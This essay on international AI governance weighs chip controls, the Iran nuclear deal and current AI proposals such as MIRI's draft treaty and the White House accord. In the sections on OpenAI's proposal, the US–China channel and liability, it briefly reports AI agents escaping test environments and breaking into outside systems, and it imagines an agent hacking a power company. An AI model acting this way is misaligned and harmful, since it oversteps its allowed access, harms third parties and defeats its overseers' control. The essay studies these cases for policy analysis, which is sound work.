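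Inspectors would face accounting problems like those at a plutonium plant. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. There may be an innocent explanation for some of the other 50,000. National trade records don't match either. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found that restricted chips were reaching China through purchases by universities.

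Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that the company's chips are being smuggled. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told a Senate committee on 3 December (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Supplier governments have also begun to act. In May, Taiwanese authorities searched several sites over suspected shipments of Nvidia servers to China, according to the OECD's *Taiwan Cracks Down on Smuggling of Nvidia AI Chips to China* (2026).

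All this smuggling took place under American export controls that China never accepted, and selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. The smuggling is strong evidence against relying on suppliers while China stays outside an agreement. If China joined, its customs officers and police could help find unregistered chips, but they would have to look for a large existing stock whose owners would have good reasons to hide it.

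A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country, which American rules generally allowed until recently. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, now requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, except for companies with American headquarters.

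Like the Montreal Protocol, the rule threatens countries that help others avoid the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security may restrict imports from a country that tolerates evasion, or make it harder for that country to buy chips. The threat is serious because no other supplier could replace Nvidia soon. But the host countries did not negotiate the rule, and they receive no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's fund. Singapore's government replied that it did not condone companies using the country to break other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with Washington (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

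Such pressure also gives hosts a reason to look for another supplier. Huawei is exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, and its next AI chip goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that in China, Nvidia's market share has fallen below 60% and Chinese firms have delivered 1.65 million AI chips. The United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since December 2025. These sales strengthen China's AI industry, but they also give the United States something to withdraw if China breaks an agreement.

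### Models that anyone can download

Control over chips does much less to limit open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Since January 2026, the best of them have been on average four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove these models' safeguards.

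A model four months behind the frontier can already do harm. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. One developer outside an agreement could put such a model on computers in every member state, and penalizing the developer later would not remove the copies.

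This too depends heavily on China. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in Epoch's cybersecurity ranking in October. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was by far the largest open-weight model and ranked third on one independent index of all models. An agreement that included China could cover future releases from the developers of both models. If members paused, developers elsewhere would also have fewer new models to learn from, though they could still close a gap of a few months with their own research.

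A small coalition will become less adequate over time as training requires fewer chips. If methods improve threefold each year, as in the earlier example, a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 3,700 in three years. Many more countries and companies will own that many, and some of those chips will be unregistered. An agreement between the United States, China and the main suppliers could include enough of the important actors at first, but it would later have to add members or keep control of the chips already sold.

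### Chinese regulators

Some proposals assume that China would join and would have a kind of regulator it now lacks. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would have each country create an AI regulator that is independent of politicians and can stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators answer to a government led by the Communist Party, and they often enforce rules in bursts when the leadership makes an issue a priority. Local officials may protect a successful AI company because it brings investment and prestige. During the 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

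These are good reasons to change the design, but they do not show that China cannot take part. The Soviet Union had no independent regulators either, yet American inspectors watched it destroy missiles under the INF Treaty. China already lets the IAEA inspect some of its civilian nuclear plants, where the agency works with Chinese bodies that belong to party-led ministries. AI inspectors could check whether chips were in their registered locations, whoever had appointed the regulator. Independent courts and agencies do not guarantee compliance either, as the charges against Supermicro's employees suggest.

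China's strong central government could help inspectors deal with an evasive company or province, but it would be a much more dangerous opponent if it decided to cheat, as the Soviet government did with biological weapons. Foreign inspectors would therefore need their own access instead of relying on Beijing's reports. China's leaders also have less to lose from refusing or breaking an agreement as their own chip industry improves. If Epoch's forecasts for Huawei are right, access to foreign chips will remain a valuable incentive until about 2030.

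## The Iran nuclear deal: all four elements in one case

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), had clear limits, intrusive inspections, a penalty agreed in advance and the participants it most needed. Iran restricted its nuclear programme, and in return China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union lifted sanctions. Before the sanctions ended on 16 January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two thirds of the total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran then kept to the main limits for three and a half years. The deal broke down in stages, so it offers some evidence of what each element achieves without the others.

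### A year to enrich enough for one bomb

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bombs usually use about 90%. Iran's breakout time was how long it would take to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it stopped complying and used all its known machines and material. Its breakout time was only weeks when the talks began. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators had instructions to extend it to a year and keep it there for a decade or more.

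They did this mainly with three limits, which appear in the text attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015):

- For 10 years, Iran would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, the IR-1.
- For 15 years, it would not enrich uranium above 3.67%.
- For 15 years, it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to that level.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, estimates that making a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, and that an IR-1 provides between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At 0.8 SWU a year each, 5,060 machines would need 5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.8) = 1.24 years, or about 15 months.

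Starting with enriched uranium is quicker because most of the work comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 3.67% has about 27, so most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. But 300 kilograms of the gas contains only 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb requires. By the standard enrichment formula, starting with this gas reduces the work by about 900 SWU, and 5,060 machines would need about a year to do the remaining 4,100.

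The next table varies the limits to show how they depended on one another. It uses the same formula and leaves out the time needed to rearrange the machines.

| Centrifuges | Enriched uranium available | Work left, SWU | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 | 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 4,100 | 12 months |
| 9,000 | 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 4,100 | 7 months |
| 5,060 | Several tonnes at 3.5% | 1,300 | 4 months |
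| 9,000 | Several tonnes at 3.5% | 1,300 | 2 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg of gas at 20% | 200 | Less than 3 weeks |

Before the deal, Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so the two months in the fourth row roughly describe its position. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) reports that Kerry, the US secretary of state, also spoke of "about two months". Relaxing any one of the three limits would have undone much of what the other two achieved.

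Breakout time is a rough measure. It covers only the time needed to produce the nuclear material, and Iran would still have had to turn it into a working weapon. It also assumes that Iran would use the plants inspectors knew about. A secret plant might have taken much longer to produce the material, but other countries might not have known that production had started.

A similar calculation for AI is discouraging. For a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations to take a year, State A could have only about 8,000 chips, not the 100,000 at its site in the earlier example. Models trained to just below the cap would also shorten the time to a violation, as a stock of enriched uranium does. If A had lawfully trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and could continue training it on all 100,000 chips, it would reach the cap in about three days.

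Iran could accept a low limit on centrifuges partly because it had little civilian use for them. Russia supplied all the fuel for its only power reactor, at Bushehr. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculates that 9,000 IR-1s would have needed 10.7 years to enrich enough uranium to run that reactor for one year. A comparable limit on AI chips would cost far more because they have many paying customers.

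### Inspections and disputed sites

Inspectors could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz every day. Instruments measured the enrichment level continuously, and electronic seals reported whether anyone had opened them. The IAEA's traditional goal was to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but at Natanz it could expect to notice a breakout within days.

To make a secret plant harder to supply, the deal also let inspectors monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the production of important centrifuge parts for 20. Iran would have had to find hidden sources of both or divert them despite the monitoring.

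If the IAEA suspected secret work at an undeclared site, it first asked Iran for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access, and the two sides had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the European Union and the three European governments could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

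Critics objected that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. This worry was reasonable for computer work or small explosives tests, which leave little behind. Nuclear material is harder to remove completely. In 2019 IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, months after Israel had publicly identified the site and Iran had emptied it.

### Sanctions without a veto

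The deal's penalty was the return of the UN sanctions it had lifted. Under the "snapback" clause, a participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto could only block that resolution, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran as it later did to protect Syria.

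The participants were supposed to try to settle the dispute first, and the deal set deadlines for this too:

| Step | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| Gaining access to a disputed site | 24 days |
| Discussion in the commission | 15 days |
| Review by foreign ministers or an advisory board | 15 days |
| Final discussion in the commission | 5 days |
| Consideration by the Security Council | 30 days |
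| Total | 89 days |

The limits gave Iran a breakout time of a year, which left time for inspectors to detect a breakout and for sanctions to return. If inspectors noticed a breakout within days and the dispute took the full 89 days, Iran would still have needed about nine months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. With the two-month breakout time of 2013, it could have finished before the sanctions returned. The table leaves out the IAEA's initial questions, which had no deadline, and the time sanctions take to hurt. Other governments would probably have used much of the nine months to threaten or prepare a military attack.

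However, snapback restored all the UN sanctions at once, and Iran had said it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. A participant that used snapback against a small violation therefore risked ending the deal.

### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He restored American sanctions, under which foreign companies that traded with Iran could lose their American business. European governments wanted to save the deal, but most large European companies left Iran, and its oil exports collapsed.

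Iran kept to the main limits for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300-kilogram limit and began enriching above 3.67%. That November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant where it had promised to do none for 15 years. On 5 January 2020 it announced that it would no longer accept any limit on its centrifuges or the uranium they enriched, as the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* records. By late February its breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*.

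These violations were easy to detect because Iran announced them. It breached the deal in small, reversible steps, apparently to persuade the Europeans to make up for the American sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 (United Nations, 2025) but did not take the case to the Security Council until August 2025. They were reluctant to end a deal they still hoped to revive. Snapback would also have added little immediate pressure, because the United States had already restored the sanctions that hurt Iran most.

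The United States tried to use snapback itself in August 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it kept its rights under Resolution 2231 after leaving the deal because the resolution still named it as a participant. Almost every other member of the Security Council disagreed, and the sanctions did not return. The United States was the government most eager to punish Iran, but it had given up its claim to snapback by leaving the deal, and the governments that could still use it preferred to wait.

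In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that let IAEA inspectors visit undeclared sites, and barred them from the workshops where it made and tested centrifuges. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants. But the IAEA no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made, so it could not rule out a secret plant as confidently as before.

Two months later Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. The IAEA estimated Iran's stock at this level at about 88 kilograms in early 2023 and 275 kilograms two years later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives an estimate of 440.9 kilograms for 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. If enriched further, this stock would be enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

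By the formula above, enriching 60% uranium into enough material for one bomb takes about 70 SWU, compared with 5,000 when starting from natural uranium. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed could have done it in a week. Once Iran had 60% uranium, a dispute procedure lasting months was far too slow.

### Bombing, sanctions and missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, mainly because Iran had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

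France, Germany and the United Kingdom started snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. In September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the Europeans did not need a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. The clause had worked as its drafters intended, but more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. Although a veto could not stop the Council from restoring sanctions, the Council could not make every member apply them. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and China continued to buy Iranian oil.

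Iran had agreed in Cairo on 9 September to procedures for new inspections. It ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. In February 2026 the agency saw in satellite images that vehicles were moving regularly around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. It could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying. On 28 February, two days after a round of talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

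The war interrupted inspections again. A US–Iranian memorandum in June would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for suspended sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). But the ceasefire collapsed in July. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran still refuses to send the uranium abroad.

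Inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that their only inspections in the quarter before November's board meeting were at the Bushehr power plant. The highly enriched uranium is still unaccounted for, although the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it survived. The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

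The attacks slowed Iran down by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with confidence. A small plant would be enough to finish the enrichment. With 200 newer centrifuges that each provided 4 SWU a year, Iran could enrich a bomb's worth of its 60% uranium to weapons grade in about a month. The attacks enforced a limit on Iran's centrifuges, at least for a while, but other governments lost most of their knowledge of its uranium as a result. Bombing data centres to enforce an AI agreement would probably cause a similar loss of knowledge.

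### Why the deal failed

Supporters of the deal blame the American withdrawal, and the sequence of events supports their view. Iran did not exceed the main limits until 14 months after Trump withdrew, and none of those limits was due to expire before 2026. If Iran had been waiting for the restrictions to end, it would have had good reason to keep complying. This is strong evidence that enforcement depends on participation. The United States controlled both the main reward for compliance and the most painful sanctions, so once it restored those sanctions, Iran had much less to lose by breaking the limits.

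The same years show that verification can achieve little by itself. Inspectors had excellent access to Iran's declared plants in 2018 and 2019. The United States left the deal even though they had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran did not return to compliance when they later reported its breaches.

Critics think the deal was weak from the start because its restrictions expired. According to FDD (2020), a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, the UN arms embargo was to end in 2020, missile restrictions in 2023, snapback in 2025 and many nuclear restrictions by 2031. The limit of 5,060 centrifuges would have ended in January 2026. Once snapback ended, Iran would have spent more than five years under limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level with no automatic penalty for breaking them.

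Iran's breakout time would also have fallen during those years without any violation. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* estimates that two of Iran's newer centrifuge types provide 3 to 5 SWU a year. If Iran had eventually replaced its 5,060 IR-1s with the same number of machines providing 4 SWU a year, its breakout time would have dropped from a year to about ten weeks, even with the limits on uranium still in place. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* treats four weeks as the danger point. This criticism supports the claim that a threshold needs both verification and a timely response, because even if inspectors had watched every new machine arrive, other governments would have had less and less time to act if Iran broke out.

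The deal's defenders can reply that Iran probably would not have accepted permanent limits, and that a breakout time of about a year, lasting for ten years, was much better than the previous two months. The participants could also have used that decade to negotiate a successor agreement, though nobody knows whether they would have reached one.

The American withdrawal explains the deal's collapse better than the expiry dates do, but Trump withdrew partly because of those dates and partly because the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. American participation was also less secure than it looked. Majorities in both houses of Congress had opposed the deal in 2015, and Barack Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave without anyone's consent. A broader or longer deal might have had more support in Washington, but it would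 have been harder for Iran to accept.

Israel was never a participant in the deal and opposed it from the beginning. While Iran was complying, Israel could expect months of warning before Iran had enough material for a bomb. By June 2025 that warning had shrunk to days, and Israel did not need the participants' permission to attack.

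## What today's AI proposals and agreements contain

No AI agreement now in force has all four elements, as the Iran deal did for a few years. The most complete plan is a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. Its text covers all four elements, but it has no members. The documents that presidents and company heads have signed are far less demanding.

The proposals and agreements also have different aims. MIRI's draft and OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would limit how capable AI becomes, which raises the questions of how others would check compliance and what would happen to a violator. The United States and China have agreed only to hold talks and warn each other about incidents, which does not require penalties. The White House accord with six American companies and Britain's planned Manchester Compact fall between these, because they address how carefully companies develop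 AI without limiting how capable it becomes.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's case for a treaty is that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would therefore stop progress towards it until researchers had solved the problem, which might take decades. A version with fuller legal text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both versions sort training runs by size:

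- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval from a new international agency. It must submit its training code and let the agency's staff see its data under supervision. The agency can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. In the annotated version, two thirds of the agency's council can make exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

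The ban would stop anyone from training from scratch a model equal to DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two well-known open-weight models of 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could still use existing models. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and it thinks a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

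The annotated version also closes the loophole that let State A start from a model just below the cap and exceed the cap within days. The draft allows at most 10²³ FLOP of further training on any finished model, and it treats every model that predates the treaty as finished. State A could therefore add only about 0.1% to the training compute of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit covers reinforcement learning but not the computation used to run a model.

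To enforce these thresholds, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. The draft requires members to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites within 120 days. Inspectors might require each site to be within 12 hours of an international airport. At first, they would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might replace some visits.

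Sixteen chips seem harmless under these limits because, at the rate used in the earlier examples, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. But if training methods improved threefold each year, after three years the same 16 chips could match in 67 days the results of almost five years of training at the start. With further improvement, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and MIRI thinks monitoring those would be wrong and perhaps impossible.

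This is why the draft would also forbid research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so interviews and whistleblower programmes could cover them. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on a permitted list, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

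### Members, outsiders and violators

MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but nobody else did, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would therefore lead the coalition and use their influence to bring in other countries, offering access to AI infrastructure as a reward and imposing sanctions where necessary.

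The two versions of the draft give the leading countries different amounts of power. In the shorter version, the United States and China are the initial members of the governing council and decide whom to add. In the annotated version, the council has 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the other parties. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority, so neither the United States nor China could veto an inspection. That would avoid the deadlock that protected Syria, but it makes the treaty less attractive to the two countries whose participation matters most.

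The annotated version also lets the agency's director-general change a FLOP limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Rewriting a treaty usually takes years, so this power would help a compute limit keep up with better training methods.

States outside the treaty could not lawfully obtain large numbers of AI chips from members. Members would have to help each other stop dangerous AI development in those states, or at least not interfere. Against a violator, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. The annotated version adds a process for settling disputes, intended to prevent unnecessary action.

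It also includes a presumption of guilt, under which anyone who exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This removes the excuse of a peaceful purpose, which the Biological Weapons Convention left open, but it also treats a careless university in the same way as a secret weapons programme.

### Objections to the draft treaty

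MIRI admits that governments do not want this treaty yet. The United States would lose its lead in AI, and China would have to let foreigners into its data centres. MIRI suggests starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, and expects leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. That is possible, but the American government's current policy, described below, is evidence against it.

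A thousand chips, only about one in 20,000 of the world's frontier chips, could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month. Epoch AI could match few chips to specific buildings, so members searching for chips seem very unlikely to find nearly all of them in 120 days.

Inspectors might not have to catch every small violation, because the low limit gives them a margin before a violation is large enough to matter. A secret run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model well behind the best ones of 2026, which many people can already use. To reach 10²⁶, a violator would need to hide about 100,000 chips for a month, or a thousand chips for almost eight years. If training methods improved threefold each year, the margin would disappear in a little over four years, so its value depends heavily on the research ban.

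That ban is the hardest part of the draft to defend and verify. A government would have to define the research it restricts, and much work on making AI cheaper, safer or better at medicine also makes it more capable. MIRI wants the ban to be as narrow as possible, and points out that governments already restrict some nuclear and chemical research. But nuclear weapons research eventually needs unusual materials and large plants, while someone can work out a better AI training method on paper and test it on a few chips.

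Since MIRI wrote its draft treaty, AI has made compliance harder to verify. The treaty allows members to use existing models, so a small team could have AI agents do much of its forbidden research on lawful chips. Inspectors would then have to examine what those models were doing, including work unrelated to training.

MIRI warned that if a model could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them, and that such controls would be more invasive. METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that models may be near this point or already past it. The draft that MIRI considered technically sufficient in 2025 may therefore be too weak for 2027.

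MIRI's proposal also lets members keep their chips, so a country could break out quickly. If members destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI rejected this option because it wants people to keep the benefits of current AI, and relies instead on strong verification and the will to enforce the rules. The experience with North Korea and Syria gives little reason to count on that will.

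The use of force raises the most serious moral objection. The annotated version compares a single superintelligence built by a non-party to "a mass thermonuclear exchange" and calls for members to treat it accordingly. But a non-party has not broken any promise. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The presumption about intent strengthens the objection, because it could be used to justify an attack over a run far below any level known to be dangerous.

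Force is also least useful against the countries that matter most. The coalition could threaten a small state that has a few thousand chips, but it could not easily coerce China or the United States, because it depends on both and using force against either would mean war between nuclear powers.

MIRI's answer depends on how dangerous it believes superintelligence to be. A one-in-ten chance that a completed project would kill everyone could justify a limited strike on an evacuated data centre, even at a considerable risk of war, but a one-in-ten-thousand chance would justify almost nothing in the enforcement plan. Most of the disagreement over force is about this estimate and whether a government could know that a particular project was close to success.

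MIRI accepts that the treaty could help authoritarian governments by concentrating chips and tracking researchers, but thinks a superintelligence controlled by one to ten people would concentrate power far more. That comparison works only if superintelligence is coming soon and would obey its owners, whereas the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect.

### OpenAI's proposal to other companies

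Altman and Brockman ask AI companies, rather than states, to accept limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also say a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold. They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

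Altman and Brockman suggest a measure on which to base limits, but they do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They also give no timetable.

Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of this, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how easy they are to monitor. The limit is also tied to human abilities, and if those include what people can do with AI assistants, better AI would raise the limit.

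An opening proposal cannot fairly be expected to contain a finished regime. The delegates who negotiated the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests also left the number to their leaders, although they knew they were limiting explosive yield. A company will sometimes hold back without a rule requiring it. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

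That pause is limited evidence that some restraint needs no verification. An escaped agent can harm OpenAI itself, so the company had its own reasons to stop. A shared limit would matter most when a company thought its next model was safe enough and its rivals disagreed.

Companies would also have trouble enforcing a limit on each other. They could agree to drop the limit if one of them broke it, but this would restart the race. American antitrust law makes stronger measures risky, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products or to boycott a rival. Governments would probably have to authorise such an agreement, and they might prefer to write the limit into law instead.

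### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China are attempting much less. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is due to meet next by November. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the title does not mean that the talks cover only systems beyond human ability.

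It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A week later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing an incident warning system as something the United States would propose to China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

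Both steps can be useful without limiting AI. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick message could explain the accident and help China stop the agent. Both governments would benefit, so no threat of punishment would be needed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside their tests, so the scenario is plausible.

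Lyndon Johnson used the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. He told the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, so that nobody would mistake them for a force entering the war.

A channel still needs rules about what to report. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement on AI could list events that require notification, such as a model copying itself to foreign computers or attacking another country's infrastructure. Without such a list, officials might hesitate to report an embarrassing accident. Officials also have to be willing to talk. In February 2023, after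 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to the American defence secretary.

Evidence matters here too, though less than for a cap on training. A government that deliberately launched a cyberattack could blame it on an escaped AI agent. Sharing computer logs would make an honest explanation easier to believe, and officials who had learned to share them might find it easier to discuss inspections later. The 1963 hotline agreement came less than two months before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the Cuban missile crisis had encouraged both, so their order does not show that the hotline led to the treaty.

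### The White House accord with AI companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
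2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord outlines a real verification system that goes further than anything in OpenAI's proposal, but the system checks only whether a company follows its own controls. The accord sets no level of AI ability at which a company must stop. Its auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival would learn nothing from them about whether it could safely slow down.

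In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, also complained that they can "define what counts as safety" (quoted in MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). A company could pass every audit by choosing controls that are easy to meet.

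The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the companies have to police themselves because outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The models are complex, but METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest outsiders can learn a good deal if a company lets them in, and the accord itself relies on outside auditors.

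David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has made a better argument for light regulation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause, through product liability, than make them seek approval in advance. A company usually knows more about its model than a regulator does, and the risk of paying large damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Sacks also thinks the fears are overblown, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic".

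Courts are already testing the liability approach. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a legal group and a law firm filed a class action arguing that the company was responsible even though the agents had acted autonomously. However, liability works poorly for the largest risks, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds what it owns, and nobody can sue after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. Lawsuits over harm also come too late to stop a training run.

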